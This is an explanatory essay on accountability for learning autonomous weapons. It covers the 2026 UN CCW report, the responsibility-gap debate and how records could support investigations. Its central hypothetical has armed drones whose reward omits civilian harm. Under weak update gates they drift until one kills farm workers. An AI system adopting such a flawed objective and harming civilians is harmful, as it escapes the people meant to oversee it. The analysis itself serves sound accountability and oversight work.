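The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The negotiators had formally stopped the clock, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

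The clause on mission parameters appears to have remained in some form. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye gave its interpretation of paragraph 36(d) a few hours before the adoption. It said the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Türkiye would have had little reason to say this if the limit on changing those parameters had been removed.

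The explicit reference to machine learning is less certain to have survived. Without it, the clause could still cover learning, because a ban on unauthorised changes applies however the weapon makes them. But the reference would make it harder for a state to argue that the clause covers only deliberate reprogramming.

Türkiye's reading also supports the narrow meaning of mission parameters. If a weapon is allowed to do anything within the limits that people authorised, it is allowed to learn to wait at junctions, unless another rule forbids it.

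The language on legal reviews seems to have become firmer. The December draft said only that states "should" conduct them, and Acheson reports concerns that this made them sound optional. Türkiye's statement lists the paragraph on reviews among those that use "must", but adds that each state has to conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. Türkiye and the United States are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so on Türkiye's reading the stronger verb creates no new duty for either.

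Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down" but notes record support for negotiations on binding rules. Shortly before the session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half of the parties, which would be enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

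The next step was left to the convention's Review Conference, due in November 2026. Under the draft report, the conference would be asked to endorse the group's text and decide by consensus how the work should continue, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. Whether any result should be legally binding remained open. For now, states that are parties to Additional Protocol I have to apply Article 36 to learning weapons as best they can, and the United States follows its own policy. Buchan reads Article 36 as requiring a new review when a state's legal obligations change. If the talks produce a treaty, states that joined both it and the protocol would therefore have to re-examine the autonomous weapons they already had, in whatever form those weapons had reached by then.

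## Who is responsible for learned behaviour

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the convention have affirmed in the UN talks that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They have not settled which people are responsible. If a weapon learns something dangerous in the field, many people will have helped to deploy it, and perhaps none of them knew what it would learn.

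### A machine without a manual

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the **responsibility gap** in a 2004 paper of the same name. He starts from the ordinary idea that people can fairly be blamed only for what they could control. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

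No manual can fully describe a machine that learns in use. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that chooses its route by remembering how hard each kind of ground was to cross. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, a lift system that learns traffic patterns strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but couldn't use that proof to predict who will wait on a particular morning.

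Matthias thinks reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it removes the line between training and use. The maker therefore has to permit some errors in use, and nobody can fully check what the network has learned, because it keeps changing. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the maker or the operator, and that society can't realistically give up such machines.

People may be unable to predict a particular error, but they can often foresee the kind of error and limit it. The lift company could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Learning during operation may also be unnecessary. Composer, for example, improves from live use but changes only when a new version is released.

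### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots*. In the paper's example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why the deaths occurred.

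The programmers are the first candidates. If they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. If the weapon learns from experience, its choices may reflect that experience more than the original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander seems a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning applies to weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, and no existing weapon comes close to that. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their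 commanders to control them but are not responsible for what they do. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the victims, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or to the officer who is punished for them.

Sparrow's aircraft has something like beliefs and desires. A drone that adjusts its weights after each strike is much simpler, so the comparison with artillery may still apply to it. However, a gunner has tables showing how widely the shells scatter, and those tables stay valid. A learning weapon changes, so its commander can judge the risk of an attack only if somebody keeps measuring the current version's errors.

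### Blame for letting it learn

The most direct reply to both philosophers is that releasing a system known to change is itself a choice. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander in Sparrow's argument had enough control to be blameworthy, because the commander could have left the weapon switched off. Wood (2024), in *Reply to "Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence"*, holds that some human is almost always responsible for deciding to deploy a weapon and for what follows.

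Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, support this reply with the case of a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one. The driver had no control over the car then but is still responsible, because the driver knowingly took the risk. Similarly, a commander may not know when or where an autonomous weapon will kill a civilian, but knows that it could.

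They concede that a gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. The size of that gap depends largely on how precisely somebody has to foresee them. If it were enough to foresee that a weapon may kill civilians, commanders would be to blame for every accident, since that is foreseeable for nearly every weapon. Requiring them to foresee something as specific as the weapon learning to wait for vehicles at junctions would excuse almost everyone. A sensible standard between these two would hold the people in charge responsible for a learned error if they could have foreseen that kind of error and failed to take reasonable steps against it. For a weapon whose reward omits most civilian harm, greater readiness to fire is a foreseeable kind of error.

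Miller (2025) argues that the commander is not the only one to blame. Politicians and officers who knew, or should have known, that a self-learning weapon was unpredictable are also morally responsible for the unjust harm it does, and Miller holds that designers, manufacturers and operators share that responsibility. Miller adds that control is a matter of degree, since a weapon may be fairly predictable if it can't update itself during a mission, has little firepower and operates far from civilians. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels.

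Others would fill the responsibility gap by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", with which a person of high standing takes responsibility for the weapon's actions. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, discusses a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which armed forces could use an autonomous weapon only if somebody had accepted responsibility in advance. The relatives would at least know who was responsible. But a general who signed without the power to ground the weapon, or the test results to know when to do so, would be accepting punishment for harm they could do little to prevent.

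### What the law can reach

A commander may have acted wrongly and still be hard to convict. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, discusses a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew without a link to them. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. International criminal law generally requires intent tied to a specific attack, but the operators had chosen a category of target, not these victims.

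Nothing suggests that this drone learned in use, so the difficulty with intent exists even for weapons whose behaviour is fixed. (If the petrol station was a civilian object, the operators may have intended an unlawful attack anyway.) Learning makes intent harder to prove, because the kinds of object a weapon attacks may also have changed since anyone last chose them.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, **command responsibility** makes military commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them, even if they didn't want the crimes to happen. But a person in those forces has to commit the crime, and a drone can't form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a fast autonomous system may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs.

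Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk, fits these cases better. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, though negligence can't. The International Criminal Court's general rule is stricter and requires the accused to be at least aware that the result will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who knew of a 5% risk would probably escape conviction there, but might still face charges under national law.

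States have much less room to deny responsibility. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains that whatever a state's organs do, including its armed forces, counts as the state's own conduct, whoever or whatever carried out the action. So it doesn't matter that no officer foresaw what the weapon would learn. But the victims' side still has to show that the conduct broke a rule. If the armed forces took every feasible precaution and the weapon still hit the wrong target, the strike may have been lawful. Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would address the accountability gap by holding states responsible instead of individuals.

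*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology itself. This seems largely right for learning weapons, since an institution decides whether anyone will test a weapon's updates.

### Three weeks and a lorry

Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a weapon that adapts to battlefield data and then mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Its author, Ayeza Areej, lists the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers and the certifying authority as people who might be held responsible. Who is most to blame depends heavily on how the weapon gets its updates.

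Suppose a state has 40 armed drones that return to base after each patrol. The original version of their software attacked 5 of 1,000 civilian vehicles in the tests for the legal review, and the reviewer approved it for a thinly populated area. The reward they learn from counts confirmed hits but rarely includes reports of civilian harm, so each day they become slightly more likely to fire. After three weeks, one of them destroys a lorry full of farm workers, which the original version would not have attacked given the same images.

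#### With gated updates

Each night, a server trains one new version for all the drones and tests it on the same 1,000 civilian vehicles. A version fails only if it attacks over three more vehicles than the previous night's version. Each new version attacks two more, so they all pass, and after 21 updates the number of vehicles attacked has risen from 5 to 47.

The **designer** chose the reward and wrote the gate's rule. A rule that compared each version with the original and allowed at most ten extra errors would have stopped the sixth update, which attacked 17 vehicles. That update came 15 days before the strike. Gradual drift is a well-known weakness of such gates, so the designer should have foreseen it.

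The **reviewer** approved the gate along with the weapon and could have asked how large a change 21 permitted changes might add up to. A lawyer without technical help might not have thought to ask, in which case part of the blame belongs to whoever failed to provide that help.

If the nightly report showed only "passed", the commander had little reason to doubt the drones. If it included the figures, the commander could see that the drones had become nine times as likely to attack a civilian vehicle, and continuing to fly them was arguably reckless.

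The **state** had every test result on its own server. It could have appointed someone to read them.

If a better gate had kept every version at five errors, and the drone had attacked the lorry because of an unusual load that nobody could reasonably have thought to test, then perhaps nobody would be to blame. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.

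#### With ungated updates

Now each drone changes its own parameters after every patrol, so the parameters of the 40 drones diverge. Nobody has run the test, so there is no figure of 47 that anyone could have ignored.

The designer didn't know what this drone had learned, but knew that it would learn from a reward that left out most civilian harm. The designer could have let the drone adjust how it flies but not how it decides whether to fire.

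The reviewer had test results for a version that went out of use after the first patrol. Without good evidence of what the drones could learn in three weeks, the reviewer should have refused approval or required the drones to be reset to the original version after each patrol.

The **commander** could have grounded the drones or restored the original version, but needed to know this might be necessary. If the manual said only that the drones "adapt to local conditions", much of the blame shifts to the people who wrote and approved it. But if villagers reported a burnt tractor on day 12, the commander had a specific warning from then on, and running patrols for nine more days without testing the drones looks reckless.

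The state allowed all this as a matter of policy. It bought the drones because their behaviour would change, so it can hardly argue that the change was unforeseeable.

When a weapon's updates take effect without being tested first, everyone knows less about how it will behave in a particular strike, but the decision to field it becomes harder to excuse. The gap in moral responsibility therefore seems small, but the gap in criminal responsibility could be large, because prosecutors would find no report showing that anyone knew about the weapon's errors. A force that tests less would then be safer from prosecution, unless the law treats the failure to test as a fault in itself.

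### What investigators would need

Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish cases in which nobody is responsible from cases in which somebody is responsible but can't be identified, such as the person who dropped the chewing gum stuck to your shoe. Poor records can make a learned error a case of the second kind.

| Record | What it would show about the lorry |
|---|---|
| The exact version in the drone, with its software and settings | Whether this version fires again when given the same input |
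| Images and other sensor data from the strike | What the drone detected, and whether the original version would have held fire |
| Every earlier version, with dates | When the behaviour changed |
| The data and rewards used in each update | Which outcomes pushed the drone towards firing, and which reports were missing |
| Test results and the rules of the gate | What people could have known before the strike |
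| Approvals, warnings and orders, with names and times | Who knew it, and who could have stopped the flights |

Engineers could run the images of the lorry through all 22 versions, including the original. If the first 16 versions hold fire and the rest attack, it would still be wrong to blame only the person who approved the 16th update, because the 15 earlier updates may have contributed just as much.

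They could also repeat the training with the missing reports of civilian harm included. If the resulting version does not attack the lorry, the missing reports probably mattered. This is only an estimate of their effect, because a more cautious drone would have made different choices during the three weeks and collected different data.

Storage is manageable with gated updates. A network with ten million four-byte weights takes up 40 MB, so 22 versions need less than a gigabyte. If 40 drones each make ten ungated updates a day, they produce 8,400 versions in three weeks, or 336 GB. The drones could instead store only the outcomes and random numbers behind each update, and engineers could recompute the versions later. But tiny rounding differences between processors can add up, so the engineers would still need some complete copies to check the results against.

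A drone that explodes on its target destroys any data it hasn't transmitted, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that on jammed missions it becomes impossible to verify what a drone saw. Investigators established from the Zaporizhzhia drone that it had steered itself with an Nvidia chip. For a learning weapon, they would also need the parameters it had at the moment of the strike. One precaution is to save a copy of the parameters at base before every flight and bar updates in the air, so that investigators have the version used in the strike even if the drone is destroyed.

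Even complete records help the relatives only if someone outside the armed forces can see them. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish its responsibility and disclose none of it at home.
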